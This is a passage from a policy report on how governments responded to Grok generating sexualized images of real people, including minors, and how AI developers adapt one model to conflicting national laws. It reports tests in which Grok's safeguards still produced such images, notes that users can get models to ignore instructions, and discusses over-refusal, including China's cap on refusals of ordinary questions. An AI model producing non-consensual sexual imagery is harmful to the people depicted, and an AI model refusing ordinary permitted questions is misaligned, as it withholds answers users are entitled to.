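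On December 31, the @Grok account posted an apology for sexualized images of adolescents, but the feature stayed on. Musk at first laughed at the edited pictures and praised X's user growth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

### What each government demanded

| | Main law | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | IT Act and IT Rules of 2021 | 72 hours, later extended to January 7 | Loss of safe harbor, prosecution |
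| Indonesia | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Explanation due "promptly" | Block, imposed on January 10 |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | Notices on January 3 and 8 | Block, imposed on January 11 |
| Brazil | Data-protection, consumer, child-protection and internet laws | Stop at once, reply by January 27 | Fines and lawsuits |

**India.** The IT ministry, MeitY, wrote to X on January 2, demanding removals and a "technical, procedural and governance-level" review of Grok (Rediff, *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content*, 2026). X's reply was long but lacked a roadmap for technical safeguards, according to Sinha's *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* (2026). The visible result was removals. Unnamed officials told the media that X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, according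 to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026). The blocked items equal about 0.1% of the images counted worldwide, though most of those images probably had no connection to India.

India's threat to withdraw safe harbor also fit the case poorly, because safe harbor covers what users post, and Grok generates the images itself. Five weeks later, India issued synthetic-media rules that explicitly place a duty on providers of generation tools.

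X's replies to Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The MCMC found this insufficient because it ignored the risks in Grok's design and operation, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). The objection is sound, since users can report an image only after Grok has generated it. Two days after Malaysia blocked Grok, the MCMC also announced legal action against X and xAI, according to LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026).

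**Indonesia.** Article 9 of the regulation requires operators to ensure that their systems don't contain, facilitate or disseminate prohibited material, according to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026). Because the article covers facilitation, the ministry didn't have to decide whether Grok or its user had made the picture. The same regulation also allows blocks for much less serious violations. In July 2022, the ministry blocked eight sites, including PayPal, Yahoo and Steam, for failing to register, according to ICJ (2023), a brief from the International Commission of Jurists.

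**Brazil.** X tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that @Grok was an account like "any other user account" and that its Brazilian subsidiary couldn't control it. On January 20, federal prosecutors, the consumer secretariat and the data-protection agency (ANPD) rejected this view in a joint recommendation, which the ANPD published. They called X a co-author of the images because the user's prompt and X's own tool produced them together. They told X to stop Grok from generating such images immediately, on every plan and version, and gave it 30 days to set up procedures for finding and deleting existing ones.

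The data-protection argument matters beyond this case. In a technical note, ANPD (2026) applied the LGPD's broad definition of processing to synthetic images of identifiable people, so the woman in the holiday photo is protected even if she has never used X. The agency had already examined how X used posts to train Grok, but this argument applies to what Grok produces.

X's answer didn't satisfy the three authorities. On February 11, they demanded proof of effective safeguards within five business days, along with monthly reports, and threatened daily fines. The threat was credible because Brazil's Supreme Court had suspended X nationwide in 2024 and made Musk's satellite company Starlink help pay X's fines from that case.

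### What xAI changed, and the tests

The company made three changes in less than two weeks. Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) reports that around January 8 it limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify through their payment details, but it didn't make the pictures less harmful. On January 14, X announced filters to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothes, and said it would geoblock such images in countries where they are illegal. X told Brazil that on January 20 it had blocked non-consensual images of real people for all users worldwide.

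ANPD staff tested free versions of Grok on two websites from January 9 to 16, after the limit to subscribers. When they asked for a nude image of a particular person without uploading a photo, Grok blurred the result and refused to remove the blur. When they uploaded real photos of an agency employee, Grok changed the person's clothes and created an intimate, sexualized scene. The safeguards failed on the kind of request that had caused the scandal. The note doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

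Six Reuters reporters also submitted photos of themselves, on January 14–16 and again on January 27–28, and asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Dias reports that Grok produced 29 sexualized images in 43 attempts, about two thirds. Dias doesn't split the figure by round, so it doesn't show how much the January 20 change helped. The Brazilian authorities' own checks still found failures in February, according to Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes*.

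X told Brazil that some users wrote prompts that looked harmless and that its systems had trouble distinguishing levels of clothing. Both problems are real. A swimwear shop may have a good reason to put a model it hired in a bikini, and Grok can't verify that the person consented. But X could have disabled edits of real people until it had a solution, which would not have required its systems to judge clothing.

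### Blocking as a sanction

A government can block a model without the company's cooperation. Malaysia's regulator directed internet providers to cut off Grok's app and website, as The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026) reports. The regulator didn't first have to win a lawsuit against a company in California or collect a fine from it. If a developer has few assets in a country, a block may be the only sanction that takes effect within days.

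The block offered limited direct protection and was more useful as a bargaining tool. Users could get around it with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. Someone in Canada could also still use Grok to undress a woman from Penang in a photo and post the result on X, which Malaysia hadn't blocked.

Blocks also take away harmless uses. A Malaysian student who used Grok for chemistry homework lost access too, but could switch to another chatbot. Blocking a service on which thousands of companies had built products would hurt the country itself far more, and the developer would know that. The threat of a block is therefore most credible against a chatbot that people can easily replace.

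Malaysia restored access to Grok on January 23, after 12 days. X's representatives had met the communications minister two days earlier and confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia restored access on February 1, after 22 days. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that X had promised in writing to strengthen technical safeguards, restrict certain features, tighten its policies and activate an incident response procedure. Both governments said they would keep monitoring Grok, and Indonesia explicitly threatened to block it again.

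Both governments gave up their main leverage largely in exchange for assurances. On January 22, the Malaysian minister told Parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to generate sexually explicit images. Reuters began its second round of tests five days later. Dias doesn't say where the reporters were, so their results don't strictly contradict the minister's statement about Malaysia, but X had described its block as global.

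A government could require Grok to pass a test before restoring access, but the test would need to be large. If Grok refused all of 100 requests to undress consenting volunteers, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. At the early January pace of around 270,000 images a day, that would let through about 8,000 a day. If it refused 3,000 requests in a row, the figure would be about 270 a day.

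### What moved the company

| Date | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2–3 | India and Malaysia send notices | |
| January 7 | | X replies to both |
| January 8 | Malaysia sends a second notice | Image tools for subscribers only |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| January 12 | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation | |
| January 14 | | Filters and geoblocking |
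| January 20 | Brazil issues its recommendation | Worldwide block, according to X |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens formal proceedings | |

The limit to subscribers came before either block, so neither block caused it, although the company may have seen them coming. Indonesia was considering access restrictions days before it acted, according to *Indonesia among first to restrict access to Grok* (Carmona, 2026). X is unlikely to have designed a worldwide block on the day Brazil asked for one. The Commission's formal proceedings came after all three changes, but X had reason to expect them because European officials had already responded publicly.

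The dates can't show what caused the January 14 change. It came four days after Indonesia blocked Grok, three days after Malaysia did and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, and newspapers had been covering the pictures throughout.

The content of that change is better evidence of X's motives. X geoblocked the feature only where it was illegal, which suggests that it was worried about legal liability. If it had only wanted to end the bad publicity, it would have had little reason to leave the feature on elsewhere. The worldwide block six days later suggests that X had another reason too, perhaps the difficulty of deciding country by country which pictures were illegal.

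Market access alone seems too weak an explanation. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but not X, so the immediate loss of revenue was probably small. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission up to 6%. App stores could have done even more damage, because removing X and Grok would have cut off new downloads on most of the world's phones. TechNave's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok in Malaysia* (2026) reports that three US senators sent a letter asking Apple and Google to remove both apps, but the letter was not an order and doesn't show that either store was about to act.

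The most plausible guess is that the Asian notices and blocks got X to remove content and negotiate, but that X made the worldwide change more because of the risk of action in larger markets. The Asian governments acted first, and their blocks may have made it easier for others to treat Grok as a serious failure. For example, the ANPD's note cites the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia, along with Ofcom's investigation, to support its own case.

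### Liability after the blocks

Brazil's investigation continued after Grok became available again in Southeast Asia. *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in April that the evidence X had submitted consisted largely of its own declarations. The ANPD's later monitoring of AI image tools also covered app stores, which have data on which apps reach the most people.

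X's compliance plan for Brazil's electoral court covers both X and Grok for the October elections (X, 2026). Seven months earlier, the company had told other Brazilian authorities that separate entities ran the two. But xAI still sought to hold users responsible for abusive images. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user.

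People whose pictures Grok altered argue that the company behind it is responsible. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes plaintiffs who say Grok made naked images from photos of them as children. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and the SpaceX subsidiary that now runs xAI's business, alleging that the companies deliberately launched Grok with weak safeguards to attract users. The subsidiary says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

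The two states rely on consumer-protection law. Brazil's justice ministry made a similar argument in January, saying that X had offered the service with a design defect. The American cases could provide better evidence of why X changed Grok when it did, because the states can demand internal documents that the Asian regulators never obtained.

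## Where the national rules agree, add up or contradict one another

The governments that acted against Grok relied on very different laws, but they all wanted it to stop undressing people in photos, so X could answer all of them by blocking such edits worldwide. Other national rules are harder to satisfy together. A realistic AI video may need labels that meet three countries' rules, and no map of the border between India and China can comply with both countries' laws.

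### The requirements side by side

The brackets show how firmly each rule binds.

| | India | Singapore | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Tools must try to block unlawful synthetic media (regulation) | No realistic fakes of candidates during elections (statute) | Chatbots may not recommend candidates (regulation) | No subversion, pornography or other listed content (regulation) |
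| Required disclosure | Labels on synthetic media (regulation); banks tell customers they are dealing with AI (guidance) | Organizations help users of AI agents act responsibly (voluntary) | Labels on synthetic election ads (regulation) | Labels on AI content, including text; companions disclose that they are AI (regulation) |
| Accuracy | Banks control hallucinations (guidance) | Reasonable effort to keep personal data accurate if it may feed a decision (statute) | Personal data accurate and up to date (statute) | No gross errors in sensitive services such as medical information (voluntary) |
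| Fairness and explanation | Banks correct bias and set explainability thresholds (guidance) | Financial firms do so in proportion to risk, from October 2028 (guidance) | Review of automated decisions (statute) | No discriminatory answers (regulation) |
| Personal data | Consent or another legal ground, from May 2027 (statute) | Correction on request, with exceptions (statute) | Correction on request, even without earlier consent (statute) | Companions may not coax out private information (regulation) |
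| Limits on actions | Banks can override and switch off models (guidance) | Checkpoints before an agent's action takes effect (voluntary) | No specific rule | Companions stop when the user wants to leave (regulation) |

The table overstates the burden on any one product because its rules apply to different companies. For example, a developer with no banks among its customers can ignore much of India's column. The table will also quickly become outdated. To address this problem, *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes a taxonomy for comparing AI rules over time instead of at a single point.

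### Three relations between rules

Two rules agree when one behavior satisfies both. For an AI-generated audio clip, India and South Korea require a notice at the start, while China also accepts one in the middle or at the end. China also accepts a short-long-short-short rhythm, Morse code for "AI", instead of words. A spoken notice at the start, in a language the listener understands, satisfies all three countries.

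Two rules add up when they require different things and one product can do both. They contradict each other when one requires what the other forbids.

Sets make this more precise. For a prompt *x*, let *A(i, x)* be the set of outputs that country *i* allows. One answer works in countries 1 to *n* only if these sets share at least one member:

*A(1, x) ∩ A(2, x) ∩ … ∩ A(n, x) ≠ ∅*

Two countries' rules agree if one country allows every output that the other allows, because obeying the stricter country is then enough. The rules add up if both countries allow some of the same outputs, but each also allows some that the other forbids. They contradict each other if no output is allowed in both countries. A country with no rule on the subject allows every output, so it can't cause a contradiction.

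Three countries' rules can conflict even when any two of them are compatible, so comparing countries in pairs can miss the conflict. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a question about a riot by giving an independent death toll, quoting the official statement or refusing. The first country allows only the toll or the statement, the second only the statement or a refusal, and the third only the toll or a refusal. No response is legal in all three countries, although each pair has one in common.

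Writers on compliance often describe rules as conflicting when they only add up. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a "moderate conflict" between the EU's requirement that people be able to override an AI system and China's requirement that the monitoring of its behavior follow state content rules, but a company can build both the override and the monitoring. The paper recommends that companies keep a registry of conflicts, recording how they currently handle each one and what risk remains. Such a registry should separate rules that add up from rules that contradict one another, since more engineering can meet added requirements but can't resolve a contradiction.

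### When refusing is a safe answer

A refusal satisfies most bans. Grok can refuse a user's request for a nude picture of a classmate in every country in the table. A chatbot can also refuse to tell a Brazilian whom to vote for, provided that it treats the candidates alike.

Refusing to respond doesn't satisfy a rule that requires the model to do something. If a companion app in China refuses to reply to a user who mentions suicide, it breaches the duty to calm the user and encourage them to seek help. An Indian bank's chatbot that declines to transfer a customer to a person falls short of the draft guidance, and a chatbot that won't discuss whether it is human doesn't meet a requirement to disclose that it is an AI.

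Some rules don't fit the formula because they apply to a model's answers taken together, so a global model needs an acceptable pattern of answers as well as an acceptable answer to each prompt. China, for example, caps refusals of ordinary questions at 5%. If a developer made its model refuse wherever national rules contradict one another, and the model therefore refused 20 questions in a sample of 300, it would fail even if each refusal was harmless by itself. Similarly, no single answer would have revealed Meta AI's unequal refusals in Brazil.

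### One video, three labels

Suppose an advertiser uses a commercial AI tool to make a 30-second vertical video, 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, in which a realistic woman who doesn't exist recommends a skin cream. The company behind the tool offers it in India, China and South Korea.

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) require both a visible label and hidden data in the file. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the details, and Geopolitechs translates it in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. The measures and the standard both took effect on September 1, 2025.

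South Korea's AI law sets stricter labeling rules for realistic fakes than for other AI output. For an ordinary AI-generated video, a hidden mark is enough if the company also notifies the user at least once. According to Shin & Kim, a video that people could mistake for reality must carry a label they can perceive for its whole length. Artistic works may show the notice in a way that doesn't disturb the viewer, but a skin-cream ad wouldn't qualify for this exception.

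| | India | China | South Korea | A version for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and place | Prominent and easily noticeable | At the edge or in a corner, with text at least 5% as high as the shortest side | Clearly recognizable | Corner text at least 54 pixels high |
| Duration | Not specified | From the first frame, for at least 2 seconds | The whole video | All 30 seconds |
| Words | No set wording | "AI" or "artificial intelligence", plus "generated" or "synthesized" | Must show that AI made it | "AI-generated" in each country's language |
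| Hidden data | Permanent and identifying the tool, where feasible | An "AIGC" field with the provider's name or code and a content number | Optional, and not enough alone | The Chinese field, which probably also identifies the tool for India |

These rules add up, so one larger label that stays on throughout can satisfy both China and South Korea. A two-second label that meets China's rules would fail in South Korea, and a small logo that stays on throughout, as South Korea requires, might fail in China. The larger label would also meet India's pending requirement for a continuous label. According to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026), India's IT ministry added that proposal to its draft amendments three weeks after publishing them.

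Under Article 9 of the Chinese rules, a company may give a user who asks a version without the visible label if its terms explain the user's own labeling duties and it keeps the logs for at least six months. India requires the tool to label all realistic synthetic media. These rules don't contradict each other, because China permits the unlabeled version but doesn't require it, so a company can turn down the request and comply in both countries.

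The three countries also treat the label differently once the advertiser has the file. China forbids anyone to remove it maliciously. South Korea's AI law puts the duties on companies that provide AI products and services, so the advertiser counts as a user and could remove the label without breaking that law. A bill there would impose labeling duties on those who publish ads.

Enforcement also differs. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that South Korea won't impose fines under its transparency rules for at least the first year. Chinese companies began labeling when China's rules took effect. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu AI's chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, though they can presumably delete it after pasting.

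The combined label puts three scripts in the corner of a phone screen for the whole video, and each new country with its own wording would add a line. Viewers may stop reading such labels, as people did with cookie notices.

### A map of the border between India and China

India and China both claim Aksai Chin, which China controls, and most of Arunachal Pradesh, which India controls. A student might ask a chatbot to draw a map of the border.

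In India, the *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1961* makes it an offense to publish a map of India that doesn't match the Survey of India's official maps. The penalty is up to six months in prison, a fine or both. Parliament added this clause in 1990. In the Rajya Sabha debate on the *Criminal Law Amendment (Amending) Bill, 1989* (1989), the home minister argued that showing an incorrect boundary indirectly questions the country's territorial integrity, while Ram Jethmalani, a member of the house, objected that the new offense required no guilty intent. His objection matters for AI because an image model can draw the wrong line by accident. But it is uncertain whether a picture a chatbot sends to one student counts as published.

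The National People's Congress' *Surveying and Mapping Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires the foreign ministry and the mapping authority to draft standard maps of the national boundary for the State Council's approval. The 2015 Map Management Regulations (*地图管理条例*) require mapmakers to draw the boundary as those maps show it. Nobody may publish or display a map that breaks the rules.

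No map can follow both countries' lines. Many international publishers draw both claims as dashed lines and mark the areas as disputed, but this would break both laws. The only safe answer for both countries is not to draw the map. A written description of the two claims would avoid the map rules, although China's rules on content that harms national unity might still apply.

China's regulations also make the task hard for a model that draws China's own line. Anyone who wants to publish a map must first submit it for review, with exceptions for simple maps such as those of a subway. The authority has up to 20 working days to decide, but a chatbot draws a new map in seconds. It would be safer for the chatbot to show the student a map the authority has already approved.

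A Chinese developer may not be able to solve the problem by giving each country its own map, because Article 24 also prohibits the export of maps that don't meet Chinese standards. If sending an image to a user abroad counts as export, the developer couldn't give its Indian users the map that Indian law requires. An American developer has more freedom, since the Chinese regulations cover maps made public in China.

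### Measuring fragmentation

*The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) counts more than 600 regulatory developments aimed at AI providers between January 2023 and June 2024, or more than one a day. The count comes from Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy and enforcement around the world that Giardini and Fritz oversee. In the database's comparison of AI rules, more than a third of all requirements appeared in only one or two jurisdictions.

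Both figures predate most of the rules in the table above, and neither measures how hard it is to comply. A count of developments gives a minor amendment the same weight as a new statute. The share of rare requirements is more informative, but a rare requirement may be easy to combine with the others. China's cap on refusals, for example, is unusual, but meeting it doesn't break any Indian or Brazilian rule. Conversely, India and China each require maps to show their own official national boundary. Sorting requirements by subject would count this as agreement, although it is the clearest contradiction between the two countries' rules.

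Lawyers in each country could mark which of several answers to each of a few thousand prompts were lawful. The share of prompts with no useful answer that was lawful in every country would be a better measure of how often national rules conflict for a global product, though it would be expensive to produce and the lawyers would often disagree.

Cost estimates are also of limited use here. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act put the cost of compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These figures cover one rulebook and mostly process requirements, so multiplying them by four would not give the cost of serving four countries. A company pays for one solution where rules agree and for several where they add up, though it can share some of the testing. Where rules contradict one another, it has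 to build a second version or drop the feature.

If those costs exceed what a company earns in a country, it may stay out. Fritz and Giardini warn that fragmentation could lead firms to exclude entire markets. This is most likely to hurt small countries with unusual rules, because a developer loses little by leaving them.

### What pulls the rules together

Giardini and Fritz note that countries often pursue the same aims, such as safety and transparency, under the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The difficulty is turning a shared aim into rules that one product can follow.

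One approach is to map many laws onto one list of controls. *SCITUS* (2026) does this for 127 requirements from five Canadian jurisdictions, using a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST. For example, the control "Establish AI Governance Committee" can meet requirements from several jurisdictions. The paper suggests that other federal systems could use the same method.

The method suits process requirements because one committee can oversee compliance with ten laws. It works less well for behavior. A control called "label synthetic video" could cover the rules in India, China and South Korea, but a company that built only the two-second Chinese label would breach the South Korean rules. A useful mapping would have to include the 5% height and the full duration, which would make it a technical standard.

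Countries also borrow laws, especially from the EU. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* distinguishes two ways EU rules spread: other governments copy them, or companies apply them worldwide because one product is cheaper than several. South Korea partly copied the EU, and Eichen also sees Colorado's AI act as a predecessor of the South Korean law. South Korea's labeling rule also had local causes. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* points out that the bill came during a seven-month crackdown on explicit deepfakes.

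Companies have reason to apply one country's rule everywhere only if it is at least as strict as the others, meaning that everything it allows is also allowed elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists this among the conditions for EU rules to have an effect abroad. A rule on the duration of a label can meet this condition, and South Korea's is currently the strictest among the three Asian countries. But when two countries require maps to show different borders, neither rule is a stricter version of the other, so companies can't satisfy both by following one.

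Mutual recognition goes further, with each country accepting a test passed in the other, as Singapore and Finland do with security labels for smart home devices. Disclosure would be a good place to start with AI. If India and South Korea agreed on the test questions and a pass mark, a developer could test each new version once instead of twice. The Reserve Bank of India instead demands that every bank validate models itself. That is sensible for a chatbot's answers about loans, which depend on the bank's own products, but less so for its answer to "Are you a human?"

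### Pressure from the United States

Trade pressure can also reduce the differences, mainly by getting countries to weaken or delay their rules. In July 2025, President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods in a letter that complained, among other things, about Brazilian court orders to American social media companies. The US Trade Representative then opened an investigation of Brazil that included digital trade. Brazil nevertheless enacted ECA Digital that September, and its electoral court issued chatbot rules the following March.

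South Korea faced milder pressure. In October 2025, the CCIA, an American technology industry group, asked the South Korean government to suspend enforcement of parts of the new AI rules for at least six months, preferably a year (CCIA, 2025). In November, South Korea promised in a joint statement with the United States that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. The AI law took effect on schedule in January 2026, but with fines paused for at least a year.

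The pause is as long as CCIA wanted, but the group's request may not have caused it. Korean companies had to prepare for the same law and also benefit from the pause. Meanwhile, the US government has helped American companies comply. In its guidance *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration advises them to check their products against the law before launching in South Korea.

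When a country drops a rule, its set of allowed outputs grows, so one answer is more likely to be allowed everywhere. But users lose the protection the rule gave them, which they would keep if countries agreed on a common label or test instead. Trade pressure works best on rules that a government doesn't care much about. A country might delay fines over labels in exchange for a lower tariff, but India and China are very unlikely to give up their border claims for a trade deal.

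## How developers fit one model to different national laws

Suppose a developer offers one chatbot in Brazil and in Canada. Brazil doesn't let it recommend election candidates, and Canada has no such rule. The developer has four options and can choose a different one for each rule.

| Option | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | One behavior for all users | Users elsewhere lose answers that are legal for them |
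| Country layer | Instructions and filters that depend on the user's country | Fails when the developer has the wrong country |
| National model | Further training for one country, or a license for a local company's model | Every version needs its own tests |
| Leaving the market | No service, or no such feature, in that country | Lost revenue, and users lose the harmless uses too |

Applying the strictest rule everywhere is the easiest approach to build, and it works however people connect. It suits bans that take little away from honest users, such as the worldwide block that X says it placed on Grok's intimate images of real people. But if 5 million of the chatbot's 100 million users are in Brazil, a worldwide ban on election advice takes answers away from 95 million people whose governments never asked for it. Google made a similar tradeoff in March 2024, when it restricted Gemini's answers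 about elections around the world. The restriction evidently didn't last, since Gemini was ranking Brazilian candidates in ITS Rio's tests two years later. The approach also fails when two countries' rules contradict each other, as India's and China's do about their shared border.

With a country layer, the developer estimates where a user is from the internet address, phone number, payment card or account settings. For users in Brazil, it adds an instruction such as "Do not rank or recommend candidates", or sends each draft answer through a filter. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a filter that compares answers with a written policy. Developers can swap the policy without retraining, so a legal team could in principle maintain one policy per country. Geoblocking is the crudest kind of layer, because it switches a function off for everyone who appears to be in the country. Developers can change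 layers quickly, but users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions, and filters miss wordings nobody foresaw.

Few developers would train a national model from scratch. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI avoids this because the cost would be prohibitive. OpenAI instead gives its finished model further training. Testing the national versions probably costs more than that training, since a developer with 20 versions and four releases a year has to test 80 models a year instead of 4. A developer that licenses a local company's model leaves the testing to that company, but also gives up control over the answers.

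OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China at all. A company can also drop a single feature, as China's two largest AI platforms did with custom personas. Withdrawing a product or feature avoids breaking the law, but some of its users will switch to a tool with weaker safeguards.

### Wrong locations, rented models and downloads

A VPN can make a user in Brazil appear to be in another country. If a developer mistakenly places 2% of its 5 million Brazilian users abroad, 100,000 people get the unrestricted chatbot. The legal significance of these errors depends on the rule. India's rule for tools that generate synthetic media requires only "reasonable and appropriate" measures, which leaves room for some errors, while Brazil flatly prohibits recommending candidates.

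For people outside their home country, the layer can be off when it should apply or on when it shouldn't. A Brazilian who lives in Lisbon can vote for president at the consulate, but the layer stays off because her phone connects from Portugal. A German tourist in Rio who asks about an election in Germany may get a refusal that no Brazilian law requires.

The developer could avoid most of this by basing the rule on the subject of the question instead of the user's location. If every question about Brazilian candidates gets the restricted answer, the rule covers the voter in Lisbon, the tourist gets an answer, and a VPN makes no difference. A political scientist in Toronto can't get a ranking of Brazilian candidates, but that is a minor loss. This approach fails for the border map because India and China have opposite rules for the same map, so the developer has to know which country the student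 is in.

Developers have a harder time locating users who reach a model through another company's product. If a news site in São Paulo runs its chatbot on an American model through a server in Virginia, the developer sees a request from Virginia. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, acknowledges that the model can't know whether such a request has a separate end user behind it. The news site knows its readers, so it is better able to add the instruction, and the developer can require that by contract. A field for the reader's country in each request would also help, though a careless customer could leave it empty.

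When a developer publishes a model's weights, the download includes the model's trained-in behavior but none of the controls the developer runs around it, and anyone with modest equipment can train that behavior away. Albergotti expects governments to struggle most with open models small enough for phones, especially if dissidents share versions that generate answers questioning authoritarian rulers. How serious this is depends on the rule. A ban on election advice still achieves most of its purpose if the companies behind the five largest chatbots comply, but a ban on using AI to undress people in photos does not, because one person with a laptop can do a lot of harm.

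### What developers promise

OpenAI has published the most detailed policy. Under its Model Spec, models operate within applicable law, including local law, unless that would cross one of a few red lines. For example, the company won't allow anyone to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or eroding participation in civic processes. If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content.

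In Brazil, this would require ChatGPT to withhold a speech that the Model Spec gives as an example of a good answer, and to name the election rules as the reason. The speech tries to persuade a general audience that "Candidate X" is the best choice, so a chatbot that wrote it in Brazil would probably be favoring a candidate. In July 2026, ChatGPT was still ranking candidates in nearly all its answers to ITS Rio, so OpenAI either had no effective layer for Brazil or read the rule much more narrowly than ITS Rio did.

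In February 2026 OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a policy on country versions of ChatGPT. Under the policy, localization may change the language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". The one pilot it names is a version for students in Estonia that includes local curricula and teaching methods.

The Model Spec had made an exception for legal compliance in a similar promise. The February policy omits the exception but keeps the procedure for marking content that a law has removed. These two choices are hard to reconcile, because a law requiring ChatGPT to drop all criticism of a ruler would change the balance of facts even if every answer carried a notice.

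On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti reported that the company was building a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by the president's brother. This version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict content. According to one person who worked on the project, the UAE hopes the chatbot will present a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The global version of ChatGPT remains available in the UAE and shows a notice where Emirati law prohibits an answer.

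Such a line seems to break the promise about facts, but the promise may not apply, because OpenAI makes it for products offered directly to consumers and a version for government staff is arguably not one. The red lines do cover every deployment. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* has the same limit, since its pledge never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity covers products like ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow its consumer principles but doesn't require it.

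OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be flexible. It is aiming for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase of its program for governments, and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) describes customization as an important factor for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

Other developers' country-specific documents mostly concern privacy and terms of use. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds a section for residents of Brazil in Anthropic's privacy policy, and separate Meta AI terms for Brazil and the UK. xAI directs Australians to the reporting channels under their Online Safety Act. Meta tells users not to upload images of residents of Illinois or Texas unless they have the legal authority to consent. None of these provisions specifies what a chatbot will refuse to say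 to users in a particular country. OpenAI also offers companies regional data storage, described in *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*, but this changes only where conversations are stored and doesn't affect the model's answers.

### Which country's law a model assumes

A chatbot that helps people with taxes or labor rights needs to apply the right country's rules. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested what models do when the user doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese, and gave them to four American and three Chinese models under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator then labeled all 2,520 answers by the country whose system they assumed.

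When seven models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of their answers to English prompts assumed American law, and 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. All seven showed this pattern, whichever country they came from. Without that instruction, their answers to English prompts were more often general or compared several countries.

A user's language is a poor guide to their location. A Chinese student in Germany who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance may get China's rules. The study didn't test Indian users, but its results suggest that someone in Chennai who asks in English could easily get American law. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the user's location or state which country an answer covers. Asking adds one question to the conversation, and either approach would also help travelers.

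Even when a model knows which country's law applies, it may not know what that law says. *Place Matters* (2025) proposes measuring this by turning legal problems from Reddit into scenarios with a blank for the place, asking a model for the relevant law, and having a person check the answer against the legal text. *CrossLex* (2026) likewise keeps the facts constant and asks for the legal result in different jurisdictions. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In that study, small models given further training came close to much larger ones and sometimes beat them, particularly at citing the right source. A developer may therefore be able to teach a model a country's law fairly cheaply.

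*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tests whether models obey the law, rather than whether they know it. The researchers used Chinese and American court judgments to write requests for illegal help, then gave these requests to ten models. The method could work for any country that publishes its judgments.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, wrote more than 4,435 questions based on Chinese and EU rules, which lawyers checked. Some questions hide an illegal request in slang or split it into innocent-looking steps. In others, the user turns out, halfway through, to be a minor, or obeying one law means breaking another. In a small trial, most of the five leading models tested missed the hidden risks, though three questions per category are too few to rank the models.

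The benchmark's scoring shows how hard it is to measure compliance with one number. Required elements count for 60% of an answer's score, and the absence of prohibited elements counts for 40%. A bare refusal that contains neither gets 40 points, while an answer that contains all the required and prohibited elements gets 60. A regulator would hardly prefer the second answer, so the two parts of the score are more useful separately.

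### Whether safety holds across languages

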